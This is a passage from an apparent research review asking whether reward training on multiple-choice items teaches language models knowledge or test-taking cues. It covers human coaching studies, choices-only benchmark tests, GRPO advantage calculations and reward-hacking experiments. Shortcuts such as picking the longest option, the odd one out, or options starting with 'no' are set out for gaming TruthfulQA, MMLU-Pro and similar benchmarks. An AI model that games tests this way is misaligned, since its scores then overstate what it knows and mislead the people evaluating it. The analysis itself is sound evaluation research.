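| 1990 | Old test, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

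The official results dipped in 1987 and then fully recovered. But on the old test, students in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The old test also used older, easier national averages. Scored against more recent ones, the 1990 result on the old test was 3.7, about six months below the official score. Teachers had apparently learned to prepare students for the new test and stopped preparing them for the old one. If so, the 1986 score was probably inflated too.

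Neither low effort on a test that didn't count nor memorization of the exact questions on the official form can explain much of the gap. Koretz and colleagues gave another group of students a different version of the district's current test a few weeks after the official one. This test didn't count either, yet the students' scores were within a month of schooling of their official results. Practice from the first test could have hidden a small effect of either kind.

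A third group took a test the researchers wrote to cover the same content, with some open-ended questions and some multiple-choice questions that had more than one correct answer. These students scored seven months lower in mathematics than on the official test, even after the researchers adjusted for the harder format using results from two other districts.

Most of the inflation seems to have come from preparation specific to the district's test, such as extra time spent on the topics it covered and the way it presented them. General skill at multiple-choice tests should have helped students as much on the old test as on the new one. Yet the gap between two multiple-choice tests was already about six months, and it was hardly larger when the format changed. The inference is rough because different students took the different tests. The adjustment for format would also have removed any advantage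 that students in all the districts gained from having options to choose from.

The results in reading were less clear. Scores on the old test fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, much as in mathematics, but official scores on the new test had barely risen since its introduction. In 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* questions this study, pointing out that neither the district nor the tests have been identified, and calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant". The district made anonymity a condition of cooperating, but the anonymity prevents others from checking the results. Evidence from elsewhere is consistent with the study's findings, however. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Kentucky and Texas both reported much larger gains on their own tests than on a national assessment.

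### Real but narrow learning

Students may have learned something even when their scores are inflated. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, Brian Jacob examined what happened after the city began holding back students who failed a multiple-choice test and threatening to replace staff at weak schools. By 2000, scores on that test were 0.3 standard deviations above the predicted level in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. Students' scores on a state test without these consequences also rose over the decade, but in most grades the rise began before the policy and did not speed up afterwards.

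Jacob then looked at the answers to individual questions. The test had no penalty for guessing, and students left fewer blanks once the stakes rose. The share of eighth-graders who finished the mathematics test went from 58% in 1994 to nearly 63% in 1998. Students also got a higher proportion of the questions they attempted right. That proportion would have stayed the same or fallen if guessing had been the whole explanation, and Jacob concluded that guessing accounted for only a small part of the gains.

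The gains varied by topic. Students improved by about 7 percentage points on number concepts and computation, which made up much of the test, and by 4.3 points on problem-solving. Jacob suggests that teachers concentrated on the skills that carried the most marks and were easiest to teach. A child who has learned to add fractions has learned some mathematics, even if the overall score exaggerates how much. This progress is different from test-wiseness, but like test-wiseness, it may not show up on a second test.

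### What multiple-choice practice can teach

Answering questions can be a good way to learn. *The Effect of Testing on Achievement*, a review of about a century of research by a critic of the score-inflation argument, reports that testing has a moderately to strongly positive effect, which is strongest when students receive feedback. It also notes that small studies tend to find larger effects than big ones, so the result calls for some caution.

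In a 2005 experiment, Roediger and Marsh had students answer multiple-choice questions and later asked them for the same facts without any options, warning them not to guess. Students remembered more of the facts they had practiced. They also sometimes gave one of the wrong options as the answer, and did so more often when the practice questions had offered more wrong options. Someone who picks a wrong option and never finds out may come to remember it as true. Butler and Roediger reported in 2008 that feedback increases the benefits of multiple-choice practice and reduces this harm.

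Wrong options in multiple-choice questions can be useful if they make students think. Little, Bjork and colleagues showed this in 2012 by comparing multiple-choice practice with practice on questions that had no options. Both helped students remember the facts in the questions, but only the multiple-choice practice also helped them remember facts about the wrong options. The researchers had made those options plausible enough that students needed to recall why each one was wrong.

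The earlier warfarin item shows why plausible distractors matter. Suppose the question were which vitamin in spinach interferes with the drug, with vitamins A, C, E and K as the options. A student might reject C after recalling that it prevents scurvy, and would be more likely to remember that fact later. The original distractors, that spinach contains caffeine or causes fever, give a student little reason to recall anything about vitamins.

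These experiments provide more direct evidence of learning than the coaching studies, because the final test has no answer options to exploit. But they were short, and they mostly show that practice strengthens memory for material people had already seen. They don't show that someone could learn pharmacology from practice questions alone.

The human research suggests that practice is most likely to teach the subject when students have already studied the material, the distractors force them to recall it, and someone corrects their mistakes. It also helps if the questions cover the whole subject instead of the part emphasized on a particular exam. Practice is more likely to teach the test when the questions closely resemble those on the real exam and teachers are under pressure to raise scores. Weak distractors should make this worse, since students can reject them without thinking about the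 subject, but none of these studies varied distractor quality during months of preparation for a real exam.

### How far the parallel extends to models

A commercial SAT course lasts perhaps 30 or 40 hours, and its teachers can explain a cue in one sentence. A model trained by RLVR has to discover the cue through trial and error, but it gets many more chances. In the survey of veterinary exams described earlier, the correct answer was the longest option in about a fifth of items. If the same was true of the 10,178 medical questions that Zhang and colleagues used, a model would see about 2,000 examples of this cue and attempt each several times. The larger number of questions might also broaden what the model learns, because 10,000 items can cover far more medicine than a short practice book.

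Students can also get more informative feedback than models do. A student who misses a question can read why the correct answer is right and where their reasoning went wrong. The model receives only a number, which doesn't identify the faulty step or, after a wrong choice, the correct answer. Because the reward makes wrong choices less likely, models may be less prone than Roediger and Marsh's students to adopt distractors as facts. But they may be more prone to keep a false explanation that happened to lead to the correct answer.

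Some of the apparent benefit of SAT coaching came from differences between the students who signed up for it and those who didn't, and some of the gains in Chicago may have come from students trying harder on test day. With models, researchers can avoid the problem of who signs up by training identical copies on different questions and comparing the results.

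## Can language models answer from the options alone?

A model can learn cues from multiple-choice questions only if the questions contain them. Researchers look for cues with a choices-only test, in which the model sees the options but not the question stem. As with reading exams taken without the passage, a score above chance means the options reveal something about the answer, although it can be hard to tell what.

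### Early tests with half the input

The first results came from natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The second sentence alone shouldn't be enough to decide. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes how two groups tested this in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier given only the second sentence could correctly label about 67% of the examples in the SNLI dataset, compared with about a third by guessing. Poliak and colleagues extended the finding to ten datasets.

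Researchers had to train those classifiers for the task. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether general-purpose language models could answer from the options alone with only a few examples in the prompt. It covered four open models on ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, largely from exams) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model significantly beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest gain, 33 percentage points, was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 reached 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a program wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

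Balepur and colleagues then tested whether the models had memorized the items. They showed the stem but made the options useless, for example by leaving them blank or printing the correct answer four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat guessing, and this happened only once, by a small margin. The test would miss a model that remembered the wording of the answer but not its letter.

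They also asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. To compare these judgments with ordinary answers, they assumed that a model would guess among the options it accepted:

- if it accepted *n* options including the key, it scored 1/*n*;
- if it accepted only distractors, it scored 0;
- if it accepted nothing, it scored 1/4.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing the options. Willing's psychology students also gained more from cues when they could see all the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time, which suggests that they could recognize individual endings as right or wrong.

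### The TruthfulQA rules

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice version pairs one true answer with several false ones. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that two simple rules are enough to answer most of these items correctly without seeing the question (TurnTrout, 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA*).

The first rule is to reject any option that implies another, because both would then have to be correct and only one can be. An item about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" lists both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" as its subject. These mean the same thing, so neither can be correct. The second rule is to choose the odd one out. If several options describe disasters that follow from looking at your reflection in a lake and one says that nothing happens, "nothing happens" is the obvious choice.

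Applying the rules perfectly and guessing among the remaining options would score 79.6%, compared with 22% for blind guessing. Turner and Kurzeja's working version, which used a language model to apply the rules, scored about two-thirds. Millman, Bishop and Ebel's 1965 outline already included the logic of the first rule.

The benchmark's developers created this weakness by accident. They first intended TruthfulQA for free-form answers, and wrote many paraphrases of each reference answer so that graders would recognize different wordings. These paraphrases then became distractors. In *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), they introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, and where possible chose a false answer similar in length and format to the true one.

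They also argued that models had probably not exploited the old version significantly. Extra options should have helped a model that looked for paraphrases or outliers, but nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with the original set. This is reasonable evidence against heavy use of the rules, but it can't rule out moderate use. A guess succeeds half the time with two options and much less often with five or six, so a model that gained something from the extra options could still do better on the new version.

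The new version has its own cues. Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple statistical classifier six features of each answer, including its length, number of negations and amount of hedging. The classifier never saw the question or used a language model, yet it distinguished true from false answers 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful cue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

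Negation is partly natural to the subject, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often "no". But it is still a cue under the definition used here. A model that learns to prefer answers beginning with "no" will score better without learning which beliefs are false.

### Classifiers trained on the options

A prompted model may fail to use a cue because it hasn't learned that the cue works on a particular benchmark. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the key from the options alone. They then tested it on items left out of the training to find out how much the options reveal.

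The last column of the table corrects scores for blind guessing, so a score of 39% on four-option items corresponds to solving about 19% of them and guessing on the rest.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Share solved, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
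| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 46% |

MMLU has the smallest adjusted share, and many of its items come from exams written for people. MMLU-Pro is meant to be a harder version, with ten options instead of four, but its adjusted share is almost twice as large. Its developers had GPT-4 Turbo write the additional distractors, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this made the wrong options easier to recognize. They found a similar pattern in YourBench, which uses a language model to write both the questions and the options. Their classifier reached 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU.

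Removing weak items from a benchmark may not stop models from answering without the question. GoldenSwag's developers kept the better items from HellaSwag, and prompted models that couldn't see the question did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag. The selection had removed cues that prompted models could already use, but left others that a model could learn.

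Training also made a large difference on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B scored 23% from the options alone when prompted and 41% after training. This may be the paper's most important result for the question of what rewards teach, because it shows that a model can learn to get more out of the options than it does at first. But Chandak and colleagues hid every stem during training, so the model could learn only from the options. In RLVR the model sees the stem and can earn the same reward by knowing the subject.

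These accuracies can reflect knowledge as well as superficial cues. When the options are complete statements, they can be true or false regardless of the question, and a language model may recognize which one is true. That probably explains part of why the trained model reached 83% on TruthfulQA, while Namjoo and colleagues got 69% from six features of style.

The form of the options also matters in law. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) finds that models can often answer one set of legal questions without the stem, but not the 1,655 four-option items in another benchmark, LEXam. The models tested included GPT-5.6, which is much newer than those in the earlier studies. The options in the first set are legal propositions that a model can judge on their own. Those in LEXam are references such as "ii and iii" to a numbered list in the stem, so a model can't judge them without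 it. A statement in that list could still contain a giveaway such as "always", but a choices-only test would miss it because the list is hidden.

### Flaws in benchmark items

Two MMLU-Pro items that Chandak and colleagues reproduce contain familiar test-taking cues. One asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The correct answer lists six components, while most of the wrong options list three. The other asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands. The correct answer is "0", and the other nine options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, so a student can get it right by picking the only option without a unit.

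Option order may be another cue in MMLU-Pro. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models score highest when the options appear in their original order, and that moving them even slightly can lower accuracy substantially. The paper interprets this as strong reliance on position. Memorization could produce the same pattern, since a model that had seen the published items would also do best with the familiar order.

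In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check whether items in 12 benchmarks appear online, have options that allow a shortcut, or break any of 19 item-writing rules from education research. They found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two of the writing rules, although some of those rules may not suit a benchmark about continuing a text. Models tended to score higher on items found online and lower on items with several writing errors. Downing similarly found that most of the writing flaws in medical exams made questions harder.

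MMLU-Pro's additional distractors lowered models' scores as intended, but some were implausible and others were correct answers. In training data, an item with two correct options is worse than one with implausible distractors, because a model can answer it correctly and get no reward.

*BenchMarker* flags an item as having a shortcut only if models choose the key without seeing the stem and the question they infer from the options differs from the real one. Suppose a question about recycling has the options soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that chooses the can because it contains the only drink is using a shortcut. A model might instead notice that the other three are hard to recycle and infer that the question is about recycling, which would not count as a shortcut. The tool found shortcuts in 21% of the items in one benchmark. This figure is approximate, because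 the best automated judge agreed with human reviewers on only 82% of a validation sample, compared with 64% for labeling every item as sound.

### Reasoning about a missing question

The soda-can example raises the main dispute about choices-only results. If a model infers the missing question from the options and then answers it, its success is partly evidence of knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied this by reading what models write before they answer.

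Twelve models answered 1,000 random items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. Each model answered with and without the question stem, and with and without written reasoning. In the choices-only test, the models were prompted to use "any strategy necessary" to find the answer.

All 12 models scored well above chance without the stem. GPT-5 did best on ARC, with 55.7%, or about 41% after the same adjustment for guessing. The results did not depend much on the prompt. Some models scored a few points lower when they could answer "I don't know", but they still beat guessing. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

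Reasoning helped more when the models could see the question. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was shown, and in 15 of 36 with the options alone. On ARC with the options alone, GPT-5 Mini improved from 46.4% to 52.9%, while Command R fell slightly, from 45.3% to 44.4%. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer added little. A small training experiment in the paper's appendix also found that reasoning helped more when the question was shown. If reasoning mainly helped models exploit the options, one would expect it to help at least as much without the question.

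The results were less reassuring on SuperGPQA, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored only slightly better with the question stem than without it when they answered without written reasoning. Much of their ordinary score on these difficult questions may therefore have come from the options. The stem made a noticeably larger difference when the models reasoned first.

To see how models chose an answer without seeing the question, one of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces, the text that models write before answering. The traces covered right and wrong answers to ARC items, with 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. The researcher identified five strategies over two rounds of reading. A second researcher labeled 20 of the traces and agreed with the first 93% of the time.

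| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Noting that living things need energy to survive |
| Eliminating a false option | Rejecting a food chain because spiders don't eat grass |
| Finding a pattern | Noticing that three options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Deciding that the item is about getting reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | Choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

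The models used shallow cues, but more often they recalled facts, looked for patterns or tried to reconstruct the question. A trace could show more than one of these strategies. On ARC, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high for traces with a shallow cue as for other traces, a significant difference. On MMLU, no strategy reliably predicted success or failure.

This result is better evidence about the models than about the items. An untrained model has to guess which cues work, and favoring "messy" numbers may be a poor guess. Chandak and colleagues' classifier learned from the answer key which patterns were reliable, and improved substantially as a result.

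Balepur, Desai and Rudinger then compared the questions models inferred with the real ones. On ARC, the inferred question had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of the cases where the model then chose the correct answer, and in 9% of the cases where it didn't. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. In the 2024 study, LLaMA-2's inferred question matched the real one in 42% of the 43 successful cases the researchers examined, and in none of the unsuccessful ones. The methods differed, so the increase may not be entirely due to better models.

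In one trace, a model correctly inferred both the question and its answer from the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum. It first looked for an outlier and found two candidates, trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal. It then chose trees because it judged that teachers ask about renewable resources more often.

The trace is hard to classify as either knowledge or test-wiseness. The model had to know that trees are renewable, which is what the item tests. But it inferred the topic by looking for the odd one out and thinking about what teachers ask, which are both classic test-taking skills. This was easy because the distractors shared a feature that the key lacked.

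### How far to trust the traces

The match rates don't prove that models found the answer by inferring the question. A model could have picked "trees" as the likely answer for some other reason and then made up a question to fit it. The obvious question to fit a correct answer would often be the real one, so correct answers and correctly guessed questions would still tend to occur together.

One such reason is leakage of test items into the training data. ARC dates from 2018 and MMLU from 2021, so newer models could easily have seen them. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger point out that no inferred question exactly matched the original, but they accept that they can't rule out leakage. A model could retain the gist of a question without being able to reproduce its wording. Testing the same models on new, unpublished items would be more convincing.

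A second doubt is whether a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A model might settle on an option for one reason and write down another. The researchers ran three checks:

1. Models usually chose the same option with and without written reasoning.
2. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time.
3. When the researchers altered the options in 42 items, for example by duplicating the key, the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

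The third check is the strongest, because it shows that the traces change when the options change. But the researchers made the alterations conspicuous, and a model might be less likely to mention a subtle preference for longer answers. The second check shows only that the explanation fits the answer, and an excuse invented afterwards would fit it too. The first could even count against the traces, because if a model gives the same answer without written reasoning, the reasoning may not have produced that answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat the traces as "soft evidence", which seems right.

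More direct evidence comes from changing an item and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The researchers did this with an ARC item on the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, and this was the correct answer. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen. The model now chose the glass bottle as the outlier, which was wrong.

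In this case the cue in the trace was the one that mattered, because the model no longer succeeded once the cue was removed. This was one item and one model, so it doesn't show how many other successes would disappear in the same way. The edit also changed only the item. The model still used the strategy of looking for an outlier, and would presumably have succeeded again on the next item where the outlier was correct.

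### What models do when they can see the question

A high choices-only score shows that the options contain usable information, but not how often a model relies on it in a normal test. Freedle and Kostin made the same point about the SAT. A model that can pick the correct option without the question may still answer from knowledge when it sees the question.

The same choices-only score can inflate a model's full score by different amounts, depending on how many answers the model knows. Suppose a model can choose the key from the options alone 56% of the time on four-option items, and does so only when it doesn't know the answer. If it knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, it will get about 11 of the other 20 right, compared with 5 by blind guessing, so the options add about 6 points to its score. If it knows only 40 answers, they add about 19 points. This calculation assumes that the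 options help as much on questions the model can't answer as on the rest, which is doubtful if the model often succeeds by inferring the question and then answering from knowledge.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models ignore the question when they have it. They searched six sets of commonsense questions for pairs that could share two options but have different answers. For example, the answer to one question might be "the sun" and the answer to the other "the rain", with both offered as options each time. A model that ignored the question would choose the same option both times and get exactly one right, which is no better than chance.

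Balepur and Rudinger built a set of 820 such questions and tested 12 models on it. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the original items, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. If a model's original rank had depended mainly on cues, it would have dropped sharply, but no model did. They concluded that the models were not "choices-only cheaters".

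The experiment is good evidence that these models used the question, but it doesn't rule out that cues affected their scores. If cues had raised every model's score by 10 points, the ranking would have stayed the same. The models were also from 2024 or earlier, and nobody had trained them specifically to earn rewards on multiple-choice items.

When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave models the stems of the items they had analyzed, the reasoning traces still showed the models recalling facts, eliminating options and looking for patterns. Shallow cues appeared too, but usually after the model had solved the problem. On a question about a turtle's speed, for example, one model wrote that some options were implausibly fast. A cue used this way is only a check on the answer, though here too the traces may not show what really produced it.

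Other evidence suggests that the options do help when models can also see the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* found that large models tended to do significantly better when they could reason with the options visible than when they had to produce an answer without them, even after adjusting for guessing.

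## Why would a reward for the correct letter teach cues?

Training can make a model rely more on cues in the options, depending on how often following a cue earns the reward compared with the model's other ways of answering the same item.

### Being right after faulty reasoning

Spurious rewards, which a model earns despite faulty reasoning, depend partly on how often such reasoning still finds the key. Guo and colleagues break down that chance as follows:

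P(key, given flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

The number of options is n, and λ (lambda) is the weight of random guessing, which can be read as the share of flawed attempts that end in a blind guess. Those guesses succeed one time in n, so they contribute λ/n. In the remaining flawed attempts, the model favors a particular option, and s is the chance that this option is correct.

Suppose half of the flawed attempts on a four-option item are blind guesses, which add 12.5 percentage points to the rate at which flawed attempts select the key. If the distractors are so weak that s is 0.8, that rate is 52.5%. If one distractor matches a common misconception and s drops to 0.1, the rate is 17.5%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing alone. Going from four options to ten would reduce only the contribution from guessing, from 12.5 points to 5.

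The term s combines several reasons for choosing the key that need to be distinguished. A model may prefer the key because it is the longest option, because the distractors are absurd, or because the model has partial knowledge that falls short of a sound argument. A spurious reward therefore doesn't always reward test-wiseness. The formula also describes a model at one moment, so it doesn't show whether s will rise during training, which depends on how the training algorithm uses rewards to update the model.

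### One training update

Guo and colleagues, like many others, train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same item and gives each one an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight responses to the warfarin item and two of them choose the key. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the two correct responses more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

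The advantage applies to the whole response, including the reasoning. If one of the two correct responses explains the role of vitamin K and the other notes that B is the longest option, both get +1.73. A response that explains the role of vitamin K correctly but gives the wrong letter gets −0.58.

When all eight responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the item has no effect on the model. Such groups are common even when the grading is perfect, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading.

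If a model doesn't know the answer to a hard open-ended question, all eight of its responses will usually be wrong, and training on that question won't change the model. With four options, eight blind guesses are all wrong only about 10% of the time. Multiple-choice training therefore keeps changing the model on items it can't answer, where a reward can come only from luck, cues or partial knowledge.

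### Why luck averages out and cues do not

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO to natural selection. They group a model's responses into recurring strategies and show mathematically that a strategy becomes more common if its reward is above the model's current average and less common if it is below.

A model might tend to answer C when it is unsure. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, C is right on a quarter of the items. For a model that otherwise guesses evenly, choosing C has an advantage of +1.73 on those items and −0.58 on the rest, which averages to zero. The same is true of every other letter. Lucky guesses push the model in different directions on different items, so over many items they mainly add noise.

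Now suppose the longest option is correct 40% of the time. Choosing it earns 0.4 on average, while each of the other three options earns 0.2. For the same evenly guessing model, the average advantage of choosing the longest option is 0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58, or about +0.35. For any other option it is about −0.12. The longest option is still wrong more often than right, so many individual updates discourage choosing it. But the average update favors it, and the effect accumulates over thousands of items. A model that learned only to choose the longest option could raise its score from 25% to 40%.

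In this example, the reward reinforces the habit less as the habit spreads, but never discourages it. Once the model always chooses the longest option, all its responses to an item agree. They are all correct on 40% of items and all wrong on the other 60%, so every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the habit.

The calculation assumes that reinforcing the longest option on one item makes the model more likely to choose the longest option on others. If the model instead memorizes the answer to that item, the training doesn't help on new ones.

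### Whether sound reasoning still wins

Sound reasoning can still win if it succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. The 2025 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* proves this for GRPO with large groups, where the average advantage of a soundly reasoned response is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

where p is the share of responses with sound reasoning, α and β are the success rates of sound and flawed reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

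In the earlier example, the model reasoned soundly in 40% of its attempts and was always right when it did. If flawed reasoning succeeds 25% of the time, the advantage of sound reasoning is +0.90. If the model can rule out two distractors and flawed reasoning succeeds 50% of the time, the advantage falls to +0.65. With a cue so strong that flawed reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, it falls to +0.25. Cues and weak distractors therefore weaken the incentive to reason soundly, but they don't reverse it as long as sound reasoning succeeds more often.

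This theorem doesn't rule out a model learning cues, because it treats all flawed reasoning as a single category. Flawed reasoning can become rarer overall while what remains shifts from blind guessing to following cues. On items with reliable cues, β could also rise, because the model gets better at reaching the correct answer through flawed reasoning. According to the paper, β should instead fall as training removes spurious correlations.

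In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several strategies are equally successful, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over. Suppose the longest option is always correct in a set of badly written items. Sound reasoning and the cue would then earn the same reward, and a model that mostly used the cue before training would come to rely on it entirely.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

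Although no particular letter gains from blind guessing, the act of guessing does, because a wrong letter costs no more than giving no answer.

Suppose four of eight responses abstain, four guess, and one guess is right. The mean reward is 0.125. The correct guess has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven responses each have −0.38. On average, guessing gets +0.38 and abstaining −0.38. If all four guesses had failed, every advantage would have been zero. Abstaining therefore never earns a higher average advantage than guessing, and training should gradually eliminate it unless the scoring rule deducts marks for wrong letters.

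### When cues should not spread

Training does not consistently reinforce a cue that works no better than chance, or one that works in some items and misleads in others. If correct options are unusually long in half the exams in a training set and unusually short in the other half, the two effects should roughly cancel. A model that can tell the exams apart by their style might still learn to favor long options in one half and short options in the other.

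Cue use should also decline on items where the model has enough knowledge. Suppose that on one group of items a model reasons soundly in 40% of attempts and is always right when it does. In another 20% it follows a cue that is right 40% of the time, and in the rest it guesses blindly. Its average reward is 0.58. Following the cue yields only 0.4 on average, so it tends to become less common. On items where the same model can only use the cue or guess, the average reward is at most 0.4, and cue use grows. The same training run could therefore teach the subject on some items and a cue on others, depending largely on how hard the items are for that model.

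Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest experimental evidence on which reward errors a model learns to exploit in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added grading errors. When the grading program flipped rewards at random, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar level of performance. When it rewarded any response containing a chosen word, whether or not the sum was right, the models learned to use the word.

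The effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models mostly kept their correct reasoning and added the word at the start, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. With "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of about 64% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 86% under correct grading.

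Egashira and colleagues then tested many three-token phrases and found that two factors largely explained the outcome: how often the phrase appeared before training, and whether responses containing it tended to be right. Common phrases caused a collapse if they were associated with wrong answers and a plateau if they were associated with right ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear.

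Choosing the longest option is like using a common phrase that is associated with right answers. Even a model that guesses at random among four options picks the longest a quarter of the time, so training has many examples to reinforce, and the longest option is right more often than the others. By analogy, a cue would probably stall learning rather than make performance collapse.

The analogy is loose, however, because a model could write "Certainly" in every response and be sure of a reward, but it can't make the longest option correct. Gupta and Joshi report that when a trigger in these experiments worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, which is evidence against the idea that models learn every imperfect cue. But the models in the arithmetic experiments could earn nearly the full reward by learning to add, and their accuracy under correct grading rose from about 20% to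 90%. A model facing questions about facts it has never learned doesn't have that alternative to relying on cues.

Evidence from programming also suggests that exploitation isn't automatic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with real software tests that let some faulty programs pass. In three families of models, faulty programs that passed the tests did not become more common during training. In one analysis, though, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks. An average over all tasks would hide this concentration, just as an average over all exam items could hide the effect of a cue that matters only on some of them.

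Random errors can also do more damage than the simple theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. One model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct, while another collapsed when only 30% were flipped. Lucky guesses are a milder form of noise because they never penalize a correct choice, but they may still harm some models.

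Finally, the reward teaches nothing when all the samples for an item agree. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on worked solutions and then applied GRPO, which added only 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem. That gain could be due to chance. Most of the remaining errors were identical in every sample, which probably left GRPO little to learn from. Similarly, a model that always picks the same strong distractor on a multiple-choice item would learn neither the fact nor a cue from that item.

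### Can the reward add knowledge?

The argument so far explains how a reward can favor some responses over others. Whether it can also teach a model something about medicine or law is less obvious, since the model gets no textbook and no explanation of its mistakes. Three outcomes can look the same on the training items:

| What the model has gained | Where its accuracy rises |
|---|---|
| Stored answers | Only on the training items |
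| More reliable recall | Also on new questions about facts it could already produce occasionally |
| New facts | Also on new questions about facts it could not produce before |

According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, GRPO only reinforces responses the model has sampled, so it can't create a response the model has no chance of producing. A model that has never learned the answer to an open-ended question will almost never write it, so there is nothing to reinforce.

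Multiple-choice items always include the correct answer, so a model that knows nothing about warfarin can choose the option saying that spinach is rich in vitamin K by luck and be rewarded. After enough repetitions it could store the connection, and in that sense the reward can teach a new fact. But the reward is the same whether the model stores a usable fact about warfarin or only learns that this stem goes with this option. Shuffling the options would prevent it from relying on the letter, but it could still memorize the correct option's wording.

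There is indirect evidence of item-specific learning in mathematics. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model on the same problems 20 times. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems rose from 69% to 77%, while its accuracy on new problems stayed at around 72%. The later training apparently taught the model to solve those particular problems more reliably. It might have memorized answers or favored solution methods that happened to suit the problems, but we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

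### Better access to known facts

The evidence for improved recall is stronger. *Beyond Reasoning* trained three models to answer open-ended factual questions without written reasoning, rewarding correct answers. Its test excluded every fact that appeared in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%, and the other two gained 13 to 14 percentage points.

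To find out where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question before training, then looked at the questions that the model's standard answer had got wrong. Training fixed about half of these errors when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, but only 6–13% when it had never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models could usually produce the same facts as the trained ones. Training made no meaningful difference on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions that the models almost never answered correctly. These results are much more consistent with improved recall than with new knowledge.

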